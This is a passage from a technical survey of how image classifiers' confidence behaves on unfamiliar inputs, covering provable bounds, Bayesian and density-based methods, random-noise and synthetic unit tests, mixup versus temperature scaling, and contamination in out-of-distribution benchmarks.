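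It is harder to determine how large a trained network's outputs become. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) did this for infinitely wide, fully connected networks in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. They proved that if such a network has at least one layer normalisation and is trained to convergence on any dataset, its expected output, averaged over the random initial weights, stays below a fixed bound for every input. Without layer normalisation, training on some datasets leads to outputs that grow without limit. They found the same pattern in small networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. Outside the training data, networks without layer normalisation continued the local trend in a straight line, while the outputs of networks with it levelled off.

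This result doesn't directly apply to real image classifiers. The proof assumes training on squared error, while classifiers usually train on log loss. The bound grows with the number of training examples, so it may be very loose for a large dataset. The theorem extends to networks with attention, the central operation in transformers, but only if they begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. A standard vision transformer doesn't quite meet this condition because it has a connection that bypasses its first normalisation.

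Ziomek and colleagues also showed that their guarantee depends on the training process. Among the weights that fit a dataset equally well, some give arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation. The ReLU theorem, by contrast, holds for any weights that meet its condition, regardless of how the network was trained. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) draws the same distinction between what an architecture can represent and what gradient descent converges to, and warns that people often overstate results about how ReLU networks extrapolate.

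### Averaging over uncertain weights

Another way to limit confidence is to use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set, and averages its predictions over that distribution. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that with two classes this can keep the confidence below 1 however far the input is from the training images.

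Let m be the gap between the two logits at the average weights and v its variance across the distribution. If the distribution is Gaussian, a standard approximation to the averaged prediction replaces m with

m / √(1 + (π/8)v)

Far out along a ray, m grows in proportion to α. Because the slope is uncertain, the standard deviation of the gap, √v, also grows in proportion to α. The numerator and denominator therefore grow at the same rate, and the ratio levels off.

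The confidence levels off at a value that depends on how uncertain the weights are. It settles at 0.83 if the standard deviation equals the gap, and at 0.998 if the standard deviation is a quarter of the gap. A confidence of 0.998 is below 1 but too high to be useful as a warning. For the confidence to settle at 0.55, the standard deviation would have to be about eight times the gap.

Kristiadi and colleagues found that treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough. Their last-layer Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the trained weights of that layer and makes it wide in the directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss. It needs no retraining, and with two classes it leaves every predicted class unchanged. For CIFAR-10, fitting it took 23 seconds, and the time to classify the test set rose from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. Treating all the layers as uncertain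 raised that time to at least 100 seconds.

The method also lowers confidence on ordinary photographs. For the two CIFAR-10 classes that the network found hardest to tell apart, average confidence fell from 96.3% to 76.4%. Whether that improves calibration depends on accuracy, which is not part of the theorem.

On uniform noise multiplied by 100, the same two-class network's average confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal 50%. No theorem covered networks with more than two classes, and their results varied. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but a network trained on all ten handwritten digits stayed at 99.9%. Applying the method to all the layers, which takes more computation, reduced the digit network's confidence to 55.6%. The last-layer method therefore does not reliably fix overconfidence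 when there are more than two classes.

The same three researchers supplied the missing theoretical result in a second paper, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They added a random function to the logits, with mean zero and variance that grows like α³. The function behaves like infinitely many regularly spaced ReLU units, so more of them switch on as the input moves outwards. The adjusted gap then shrinks like α/√α³, or 1/√α, so going 100 times further out cuts it to a tenth. Under the same kind of approximations, they proved that confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes.

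The method takes little extra computation, but it adds negligible variance close to the training images, so it has little benefit there. To affect inputs that resemble images, Kristiadi and colleagues also had to add the random function to the network's hidden layers. Tuning the function's size on noise images improved the separation of unfamiliar images from ordinary ones but made the ECE on ordinary images slightly worse.

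### Attaching a density model

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, brought the fading influence of radial basis functions to a ReLU classifier. They trained it together with two density models, which estimate how common an image is. One, d_in, is for images from the classifier's own task, and the other, d_out, is for images in general. The probability of class k becomes

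pₖ = w × qₖ + (1 − w)/K, with w = d_in / (d_in + d_out)

where qₖ is the classifier's ordinary softmax probability. If the two densities are equal, a ten-class classifier that would have been 100% confident reports 55%. If the general density is 100 times higher, it reports 10.9%. The chosen class never changes.

Each density model is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, bell-shaped bumps centred at different points. During training, Meinke and Hein enforced the requirement that every bump in the general model be wider than every bump in the task model. The task density then falls faster with distance than the general density, so w tends to zero and the confidence tends to 1/K. Their theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class probability can exceed (1 + ε)/K.

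They also proved a bound that applies to real images and limits their classifier's confidence everywhere within a given radius of an image. For each of 200 images of uniform noise, they calculated the largest surrounding ball in which the classifier's confidence couldn't exceed 1.1/K, or 11% with ten classes. They then searched the same balls for images that would fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. In every ball, they found an image that the network classified with more confidence than its median for test photographs.

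The method needs a large collection of general images for training, and the paper uses 80 million small pictures from the web. The paper reports no loss of accuracy, but the error rate rose from 5.6% with an ordinary network to 5.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100.

### Guarantees for a deployed classifier

A mixture of Gaussians describes photographs only crudely. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) point out in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that it gives no guarantee for images close to the training set, such as photographs of unfamiliar objects. They replaced the density models with a small second network that estimates the probability w that an image belongs to the task. The formula for pₖ stays the same, and the main classifier can have any architecture.

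The second network is also a ReLU network, so the argument about rays applies to it too, and they used this by forcing all the weights in its last layer to be negative. The values entering that layer are never negative, so as these values grow along a ray, the score for "belongs to the task" can only fall, and the confidence tends to 1/K. This requires the values to grow, which they did in every case they checked.

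They calculated, layer by layer, the highest value that w could reach if every pixel in an image changed by up to 0.01. If w can't exceed 0.05, for example, a ten-class classifier's confidence can't exceed 14.5%. The second network takes up less than a third as much memory as the main one, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, against 95.01% for an ordinary network.

Because the bound holds for each image, it also guarantees a minimum AUROC when each pixel of the unfamiliar images changes by at most 0.01. Meinke and colleagues compared this minimum with the AUROC on unchanged images and with the lowest AUROC they could reach by searching for harmful changes.

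| Training set | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, unchanged | AUROC after search | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 99.9% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 91.5% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 98.9% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

The guarantees look weak because the worst case is bad. The search came within a point of the guaranteed figure every time, so a better proof could raise that figure by a point at most. The worst case is even worse for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, whose AUROC for house numbers fell from 93.8% to 0.3%. Even with the second network, no useful bound was possible on the false-positive rate at 95% detection.

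A certificate like this is valuable for a deployed classifier because it applies to the actual weights in use. But it covers only one image and its close neighbours, since 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. It can't cover the next photograph of an unfamiliar object, because a proof needs a precise description of the inputs, and nobody has one for "photographs of things outside the class list". The second network learned from examples of such photographs, and only tests can show how well it handles others. Proofs are even further from covering labelled images in fog or from a new scanner, because calibration on those images depends on how often the classifier is right, and none of these theorems involves the correct answers.

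## Tests on images made of random noise

The theorems don't predict how confident an ordinary network will be about a valid image of static, so this has to be tested. The small network that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on handwritten digits did badly. It classified 98.3% of the test digits correctly, but its confidence on static was 91%, higher than the 86% it averaged on the digits it misclassified.

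Its confidence was still informative as a ranking, because most digits scored even higher than static:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Gaussian static | 91% | 90% |
| Digits | Uniform static | 83% | 99% |
| Digits | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| Digits | Black-and-white photographs | 87% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian static | 77% | 97% |
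| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian static | 77% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |

The two CIFAR networks had the same average confidence on random noise, but the CIFAR-100 network's confidence separated noise from photographs less well, presumably because its confidence on the photographs was lower (it misclassified 21% of them). Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that raw confidence is misleading as a probability but useful for detection.

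The first two rows are for the same network and differ only in the distribution of the noise images' pixel values, but the AUROC goes from 90% to 99%.

### Several tests called "Gaussian noise"

The mean of Gaussian noise sets an image's average brightness, and the standard deviation sets its contrast. Papers that report results on "Gaussian noise" have used quite different values for the two. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe theirs simply as random normal noise. Thulasidasan and colleagues matched the mean and variance of the training set, so their noise images had about the same brightness and contrast as the training photographs.

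Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used Gaussian noise with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, then clipped every value to the range from 0 to 1. Before clipping, 31% of the values are below 0 and another 31% are above 1, so about 62% end up fully dark or fully bright. Each pixel has three colour values, so the image is a speckle of strong colours. Clipping also reduces the standard deviation to about 0.43.

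*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) also uses a mean of 0.5, but draws each image's standard deviation at random from seven values between 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.05, 95% of the pixel values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the image is an even grey with faint grain.

| Test | Mean | Standard deviation before clipping | Values clipped to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | That of the training set | That of the training set | Depends on the training set |
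| Liang and colleagues | 0.5 | 1 | 62% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0% to 32% |

Preprocessing can change the noise again. For example, halving an image's width and height by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels also halves the standard deviation of the noise.

How the noise is generated affects the results. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet, a convolutional network with many connections between its layers, on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes. Its AUROC was 80.4% for their Gaussian noise and 64.3% for uniform noise. Noise results from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless each paper describes how the noise was generated.

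### Static tends to pass or fail as a block

Liang and colleagues also trained two copies of a 28-layer Wide ResNet, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, and set each network's confidence threshold so that 95% of ordinary photographs passed. Only 0.3% of Gaussian noise images passed with the CIFAR-10 network, but 99.2% passed with the CIFAR-100 network, even though its AUROC was 84.3%.

Both figures make sense if all static images get nearly the same confidence. Suppose each gets exactly c. The AUROC is then the share of ordinary photographs that score above c. If that share is below 95%, the threshold that accepts 95% of photographs lies below c, so all the static passes; if the share is above 95%, none does. With the CIFAR-100 network, about 84% of the photographs ranked above the static, so nearly all the static passed.

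Images of static are very similar to one another in ways that may matter to a network. In a CIFAR-sized image of uniform static, the average of the 3,072 values is within about 0.01 of 0.5 in 95% of cases, while a photograph can be anywhere from nearly black to nearly white. A small change in the network or the threshold can therefore move the pass rate on static from almost 0% to almost 100%, and the AUROC is the steadier measure.

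### Mixup and the test of 2019

Several groups have tried to lower confidence on static by changing how the network trains. Mixup is a simple example, and it doesn't require any noise images. Each training step takes two random training images, xᵢ and xⱼ, with labels yᵢ and yⱼ, and blends them:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label is a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. The mixing weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. With a smaller α, most values are close to 0 or 1, so one image dominates the blend. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training. With a very large α, nearly every blend is half and half.

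If λ is 0.7 and the two images show a cat and a dog, the target is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The loss is −0.7 log p(cat) − 0.3 log p(dog). Its lowest value is 0.61, when the network gives exactly those two probabilities. A confidence of 0.99 in "cat" raises the loss to 1.39. In ordinary training, more confidence in a correct answer always lowers the loss, which Guo and colleagues suggested as the mechanism behind overconfidence.

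The blended labels seem to be essential. When Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images but gave each blend only the nearer image's label, calibration did not improve as it did with full mixup.

The noise test used VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, trained on the ten classes of STL-10. It compared ordinary training with mixup at α = 0.4, temperature scaling of the ordinary network, and Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time and averages the predictions, here over ten runs. The unfamiliar images were Gaussian static and photographs of ImageNet classes that the network had never seen.

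| Method | AUROC, Gaussian static | AUROC, unseen ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.28% | 80.57% |
| Mixup | 95.93% | 83.28% |
| Temperature scaling | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| Dropout | 70.57% | 78.93% |

Mixup was the best method in both columns, but it gained 23 points on random noise and less than 3 on photographs. The noise test alone would have greatly overstated its benefit. Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge that these tests covered only one network design and two sets of unfamiliar images.

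It isn't obvious why mixup should help with static at all. Every blend lies on the straight line between two training images, and static lies nowhere near such a line, so the network has no training on anything like it. To see what happens further out, Thulasidasan and colleagues moved real images away from the training set in a random direction:

X′ = X + μd̂

where d̂ is the direction and μ is the size of the step. As mentioned earlier, the ordinary network's confidence fell and then climbed again, which fits the theorem about ReLU networks. The mixup network's confidence declined gradually, and so did its accuracy. At μ = 100 it still classified about 25% of the images correctly, while the ordinary network was only guessing.

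The temperature-scaled network's confidence dropped sharply at μ = 0.01, when the object in the image was still largely intact, so a system with a fixed confidence threshold would have rejected many usable images.

The theorem also applies to the mixup network, because mixup changes the training and not the architecture. The network's confidence should therefore climb back towards 100% far enough from the training data. The experiment suggests that mixup delays this rise, at least in one network.

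### How temperature changes the ranking

Lower confidence on every image can't by itself explain why temperature scaling did so badly in the 2019 test, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For the AUROC to fall from 73.28% to 54.2%, the two scores must have switched order or become tied in at least 19% of all pairs of one photograph and one static image.

An earlier example showed that a change of temperature can reverse the order of two images. A similar pair, with the leads of the winning class added, shows why:

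| Logits | Lead over second place | Average lead | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2.9, −10 | 0.1 | 6.55 | 0.525 | 0.442 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.576 | 0.356 |

At T = 1 the second image has the higher confidence, and at T = 10 the first does. The order switches at about T = 1.3. At a low temperature, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the two highest logits, because the exponential makes the contribution of classes with much lower logits almost zero. The first image's top two classes are nearly tied, so its confidence is close to one half. At a high temperature every class contributes, and the first image has the higher confidence because its top logit is far above its third.

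Liang and colleagues worked this out for any number of classes. Let U₁ be the winning logit's average lead over the other K − 1 classes and U₂ the average of the squared leads. When T is large, the confidence is approximately

1 / (K − (K − 1)(U₁ − U₂/2T)/T)

A larger average lead raises the confidence, while more uneven leads lower it by increasing U₂. The U₂ term is divided by an extra factor of T, so it matters less as the temperature rises, and in the limit the ranking depends only on the average lead.

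Whether this helps depends on which kind of image has the uneven leads. Liang and colleagues found that the familiar photographs did. Given a picture of a dog, their CIFAR-10 network produced a high logit for "dog", one not far below it for "cat", and much lower ones for the vehicles. On unfamiliar images, the losing logits were closer together. Among images with the same average lead, the familiar ones therefore had the larger U₂, which lowered their confidence at ordinary temperatures. Raising the temperature removed this effect, and detection improved until about T = 100, then hardly changed.

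This is the opposite of the 2019 result. In Belghazi and Lopez-Paz's experiment, temperature scaling made almost no difference. The three results are compatible because the effect depends on the pattern of logits in each network. In the VGG-16 network, static may have produced logits like those in the first row of the table, and photographs may have produced logits like those in the second. This is a guess, since the paper does not report the fitted temperature or the logits. The 54.2% comes from one network and may not apply to others.

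A temperature that is good for detection can be useless for calibration. In a ten-class network at T = 1,000, the confidence is 0.1014 if the top class's logit is 15 above each of the others, and 0.1005 if it is only 5 above. A threshold between these two values would separate the two cases, but neither value is a usable estimate of the chance that the answer is correct.

### Mixup on ordinary images

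On static, mixup easily beat temperature scaling. On labelled test images from the same source as the training set, it usually doesn't. Liu and JaJa (2020), in *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration*, compared the two on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures, while testing a method of their own. These are the expected calibration errors:

| Training set | Network | Ordinary training | Temperature scaling | Mixup |
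|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 16.40% | 2.08% | 4.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 22.96% | 1.98% | 2.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 12.17% | 2.34% | 2.29% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | DenseNet | 13.98% | 3.45% | 3.70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet | 24.95% | 4.83% | 5.87% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Wide ResNet | 22.39% | 10.15% | 8.73% |

Both methods removed most of the error, and temperature scaling did better in four of the six cases. Some differences are small enough that grouping the answers differently might reverse them.

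Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* that networks trained with mixup are harder to recalibrate afterwards than ordinary ones, which is a problem for combining mixup with a fitted temperature. Mixup can therefore look good when no network is recalibrated but lose its advantage when all of them are. This finding concerns labelled images and doesn't change the result on random noise.

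There is also a theoretical argument for mixup in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024). The paper considers overlapping classes, where some images are equally likely to belong to either of two classes. A classifier should give each of the two classes a probability of one half on such an image. But an ordinary network that fits all its training data is very confident about every training image, including the ambiguous ones. The paper assumes that the network's logits change little near those images, so the network is also confident in one class on new images in the overlap.

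A single temperature can't fix this. Raising it moves the probabilities towards an even split among all classes, but the right answer is an even split between two. With 100 classes, the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" would go from nearly 1 and 0 towards 0.01 each, never reaching 0.5 each. Chidambaram and Ge proved that when the overlap is large, the error after temperature scaling grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, as it would for a classifier that gave every class the same probability, even if one chooses the temperature knowing the true probabilities. For a modified form of mixup, the error in their main one-dimensional example stays below a constant however much the classes overlap, because points in the overlap arise as blends of both classes.

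The modification blends d + 1 images at a time, where d is the number of values in an image, so each blend would need 3,073 images for CIFAR-10. Chidambaram and Ge call this unreasonable in practice and conjecture that blending two images is enough for real networks. Their experiments are consistent with this conjecture. When they added wrong labels to standard training sets, which makes the classes overlap, networks trained with ordinary mixup were much better calibrated than networks trained without it.

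The theory covers ambiguous images of known classes, which doesn't include static. The noise results fit its general idea that training can constrain a network where it has no data, while adjustments made after training can't. But nobody has proved that mixup lowers confidence on static.

### Seventeen synthetic tests

Random noise is only one kind of image that a program can generate. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled 17 kinds to test classifiers trained on ImageNet, with 400 images of each, saved in the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet pictures. The researchers call these image sets unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of software.

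Three of the 17 image types are static: uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and Rademacher noise, which sets each colour value to 0 or 1 with equal probability. A fourth shuffles the pixels of a real photograph, which keeps its colours but destroys their arrangement. Five more are smoother, including blurred static, which looks like soft clouds of colour, and blobs with sharp edges. The remaining eight contain no noise: all black, all white, a random grey, a single random colour, two kinds of picture with three coloured bands, horizontal stripes, and vertical stripes.

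Bitterwolf and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ImageNet photographs pass, and count a test as failed if more than 10% of its images also pass. They suggest the 10% limit, but users can choose another. They report the number of failed tests and recommend against averaging the pass rates with those on photographs. They argue that a 20% pass rate on single-colour images would be a serious fault but would hardly show in an average over many kinds of image.

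They ran the tests on 26 trained networks, combined with up to eleven scores for telling unfamiliar images from ordinary ones. The simplest score is confidence. Others use the features in the network's second-to-last layer. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds an extra logit that grows when the features point in directions that are rare in the training data. The cosine score uses only the angle between an image's features and the class averages.

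The table shows the percentage of images that passed with two of the networks. One is a vision transformer first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,800 classes, and the other is a ConvNeXt trained only on the usual 1,000 classes.

| Network | Score | Black | White | Horizontal stripes | Rademacher noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Confidence | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
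| Vision transformer | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | ViM | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | Confidence | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 27.5 | 0 |

The Mahalanobis score and ViM, when used with the ConvNeXt, accepted every black frame as an ordinary photograph. A covered lens or a broken camera produces such frames. These two scores and a variant of the Mahalanobis score each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, while the cosine score did so on 7. Yet the feature-based scores that failed here were often among the best on NINCO, a separate set of real photographs of unfamiliar objects built by Bitterwolf and colleagues.

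Plain confidence did fairly well on noise. It rejected every Gaussian noise image when used with a ConvNeXt trained on the larger ImageNet, and with a vision transformer not trained on it. But it failed 11 of the 17 tests with BiT-m, a large convolutional network from the ResNet family, accepting 48% of the Gaussian noise images, 81% of the shuffled photographs and 93% of the photographs blurred after shuffling. The Mahalanobis score, which had failed badly with the ConvNeXt, accepted no images in any of the 17 tests with BiT-m.

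How well a score detects noise therefore depends on the network, so one has to test the combination of network and score that will be used.

The test is also lenient. For a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 in the same paper, the threshold was 38% confidence. With that threshold, a thousand-class network could give every noise image a confidence of 37%, 370 times the minimum of 0.1%, and still pass.

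### What a noise test is worth

Noise tests are easy to run, since a few lines of code produce as many images as anyone wants, and another laboratory can reproduce them from the recipe. They also avoid arguments about labels, because noise contains no objects to recognise. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in many of the photographs that researchers use as unfamiliar images, and a network that recognises such an object is penalised for a correct answer. Noise tests also catch gross faults that photographs miss, such as the black frames above.

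Random noise is often a hard test of an ordinary network's confidence, despite the usual objection that it is too easy because it looks nothing like a photograph. People can easily tell the two apart, but for Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-100 network and Thulasidasan and colleagues' VGG-16, noise was harder to separate from in-distribution images than out-of-distribution photographs were.

The objection is stronger once somebody sets out to pass the test. Liang and colleagues combined a high temperature with a second step, which changes every pixel very slightly in whichever direction raises the confidence. Familiar images tend to gain more from this than unfamiliar ones. With the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of unfamiliar images that passed changed as follows:

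| Unfamiliar images | Plain confidence | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian static | 99.2% | 1.0% |
| Uniform static | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| Small ImageNet photographs, shrunk | 79.2% | 55.9% |
| Photographs of scenes (iSUN), shrunk | 82.7% | 57.3% |

Random noise had been the hardest kind of image to detect and became by far the easiest, with a near-perfect score, but more than half the photographs still went undetected. The score on noise was therefore a poor guide to performance on photographs. Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the pixel changes separately for each kind of unfamiliar image, using 1,000 examples of it, although they report that the choice of examples made little difference.

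The more serious weakness is that ten thousand images of static made by one recipe differ so little in their overall statistics that they amount to only a few independent tests. The large sample therefore makes the result look more certain than it is. A detector can also pass by measuring a single property. In static drawn from a uniform distribution, neighbouring values differ by a third of the full range on average, far more than in most photographs. A program that only compared neighbouring pixels would catch nearly all of this static without using the classifier, but it would accept an all-black frame and almost any photograph of an unfamiliar object.

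The 17 synthetic tests reduce this weakness by covering more kinds of image, though some of the tests have no variety within them. All 400 black images, for example, differ only in size and file format. A noise test is therefore most useful for ruling out a classifier by exposing a definite fault, since a pass leaves most of the important questions unanswered.

Researchers still use these tests. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images for research on unfamiliar inputs, includes 25 kinds of synthetic images, with 500 images of each kind. Among them are uniform, Gaussian and Rademacher noise, and new variants that are closer to the dataset's own pictures. But its experiments use a ResNet-18 and a compact transformer, both small and well-established designs, and the networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested date from 2022 or earlier. These results don't show how the large image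 models of 2025 and 2026 behave, so anyone who relies on a newer classifier's confidence has to test that classifier directly.

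## Tests on objects outside the class list

Photographs of unfamiliar objects are a more realistic test than static, because a classifier in use will eventually be given an image of something it has no class for. They are also harder to collect, because someone has to check that none of the known classes appears in them.

The easiest way to get images of objects outside the class list is to borrow a second dataset, such as close-ups of textures for an ImageNet classifier. But the two datasets can also differ in camera, framing and file compression, and a detector may respond to those differences instead of the objects. Holding some classes out of a single dataset avoids this problem but requires training a new classifier without them. Researchers can also choose images individually, and ImageNet-O, a popular test set, combines this with borrowing. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, its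 makers took images from the larger ImageNet whose classes are not among the usual thousand, and kept 2,000 that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. A ResNet-50's result on ImageNet-O therefore reflects some of its worst cases, not how often it assigns high confidence to unfamiliar objects.

All these tests measure whether confidence drops when the object is unfamiliar. Like the tests on static, they can't show whether a confidence score matches the probability that the answer is right, because every answer on the class list is wrong.

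### Similar and distant objects

Unfamiliar objects are harder to detect when they resemble a known class. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) traces this to the features in a network's second-to-last layer. Each class has features that are usually active for its members. An object unlike any known class activates few of the features of the class the network picks, whereas a similar object activates them much as a real member would. For example, ImageNet has a class for bagels but none for doughnuts, which have the same ring shape.

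Shin and Kim compared 18 scores on networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for plain confidence and for a recent version of the Mahalanobis score, which scales every image's features to the same length before measuring distances.

| Network | Score | Similar objects | Distant objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Confidence | 73.5% | 86.0% |
| Vision transformer | Normalised Mahalanobis | 79.9% | 93.3% |
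| ResNet-50 | Confidence | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Normalised Mahalanobis | 74.7% | 95.1% |
| Swin-T (a small transformer) | Confidence | 76.8% | 86.3% |
| Swin-T (a small transformer) | Normalised Mahalanobis | 78.9% | 93.7% |

The distance score beat confidence by 7 to 10 points on distant objects. On similar objects, it was 6 points better with the vision transformer and 2 points better with Swin-T, but 1 point worse with the ResNet-50. Shin and Kim then added a measure of how unusual the image is for the predicted class, using only the 16 directions in which that class is most active. This improved the AUROC on similar objects for every score on every network they tried, but the best result on these three networks was still below 82%.

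Researchers use their judgement to decide which objects count as distant. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they usually treat small ImageNet photographs as similar and photographs of places as distant. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that plain confidence has an AUROC of 88.9% on both.

### Classes held out of ImageNet

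In 2021, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz built a large held-out-class test from ImageNet. They used a small ResNet to compute the average features of each class, then repeatedly merged the most similar groups of classes until two remained. They trained classifiers on 266 classes from one group and held out 266 from the other as the unfamiliar ones. Because all the photographs come from ImageNet, differences between datasets can't help separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. But similar classes tend to end up in the same group, so few held-out classes closely resemble a known one. This probably makes the test easier than a random split would.

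They compared eight ways of training a network, with sixty runs of each. Of the uncertainty measures they tried, entropy separated the two groups best, ahead of plain confidence. The table shows entropy results for 50-layer ResNets. "Caught" is the share of unfamiliar images rejected by a threshold that passes 95% of ordinary validation images. The ensembles average the outputs of five networks.

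| Training method | AUROC, one network | AUROC, ensemble | Caught, one network | Caught, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.9% | 87.4% | 38.2% | 37.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.9% | 87.2% | 35.7% | 37.3% |
| Mixup | 86.0% | 87.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| Softened labels | 84.3% | 85.6% | 31.8% | 33.5% |
| MIMO | 87.1% | 85.8% | 40.3% | 33.6% |

MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output) trains one network to classify several images at once. At test time, the network takes copies of a single image and averages its predictions, which imitates an ensemble with less computation.

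Belghazi and Lopez-Paz recommend either an ensemble of ordinary networks or a single MIMO network, but the differences are small, and their results suggest how much of them is chance. Two of the eight methods train an ordinary network and attach an extra module that doesn't affect the entropy, so they should match ordinary training exactly. Their AUROCs were 85.9% and 86.0%, about a point below ordinary training, and they caught 36.5% and 35.8%. MIMO's lead of 0.2 points in AUROC is much smaller than that gap. Mixup, which had gained nearly 3 points on unseen ImageNet classes in the 2019 test, gained nothing here.

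The ensemble of ordinary networks improved calibration on the known classes, cutting the ECE from 5.0% to 3.0%, but it detected no more unfamiliar images than a single network.

### Known objects in "unfamiliar" photographs

Many photographs in these test sets show a class the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues found this by inspecting 400 random images from each of the sets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. Sometimes the class lists overlap. The Places set includes "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases the picture happens to include a known object, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky, a plate beside a table knife, or a zebra as an example of a striped texture.

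The test penalises a classifier for recognising ImageNet objects that also appear in the photographs, so better classifiers can score worse. One photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer lost a point for confidently recognising the oranges, while a ResNet-50 gained a point for guessing "squirrel monkey" with low confidence.

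The table combines these inspections with newer measurements by Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, 2026). They tested EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, on the full sets and on the inspected samples after Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed the known objects. The pass rate is the share of images accepted at the usual 95% threshold, using the best of 21 scores for each set.

| Test set | Images showing a known class | Pass rate, full set | Pass rate, cleaned sample |
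|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

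Cleaning lowered the pass rate on every set, and the average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. (Some of the cleaned samples are small, with as few as 151 images, so differences of a few points between them mean little.)

On Places, a perfect detector would accept about 57% of the images, which is 95% of those that show a known class. The tested detector accepted only 25.3%, so it must have rejected most of the images with known objects. Many of these objects are presumably small or in the background, and a classifier that recognized them would score worse on this test.

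Contamination also hides differences between scores. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the known objects from Species, a vision transformer's pass rate fell by about 26 points with plain confidence and by 33 with the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score's advantage had therefore looked smaller on the full set than it was.

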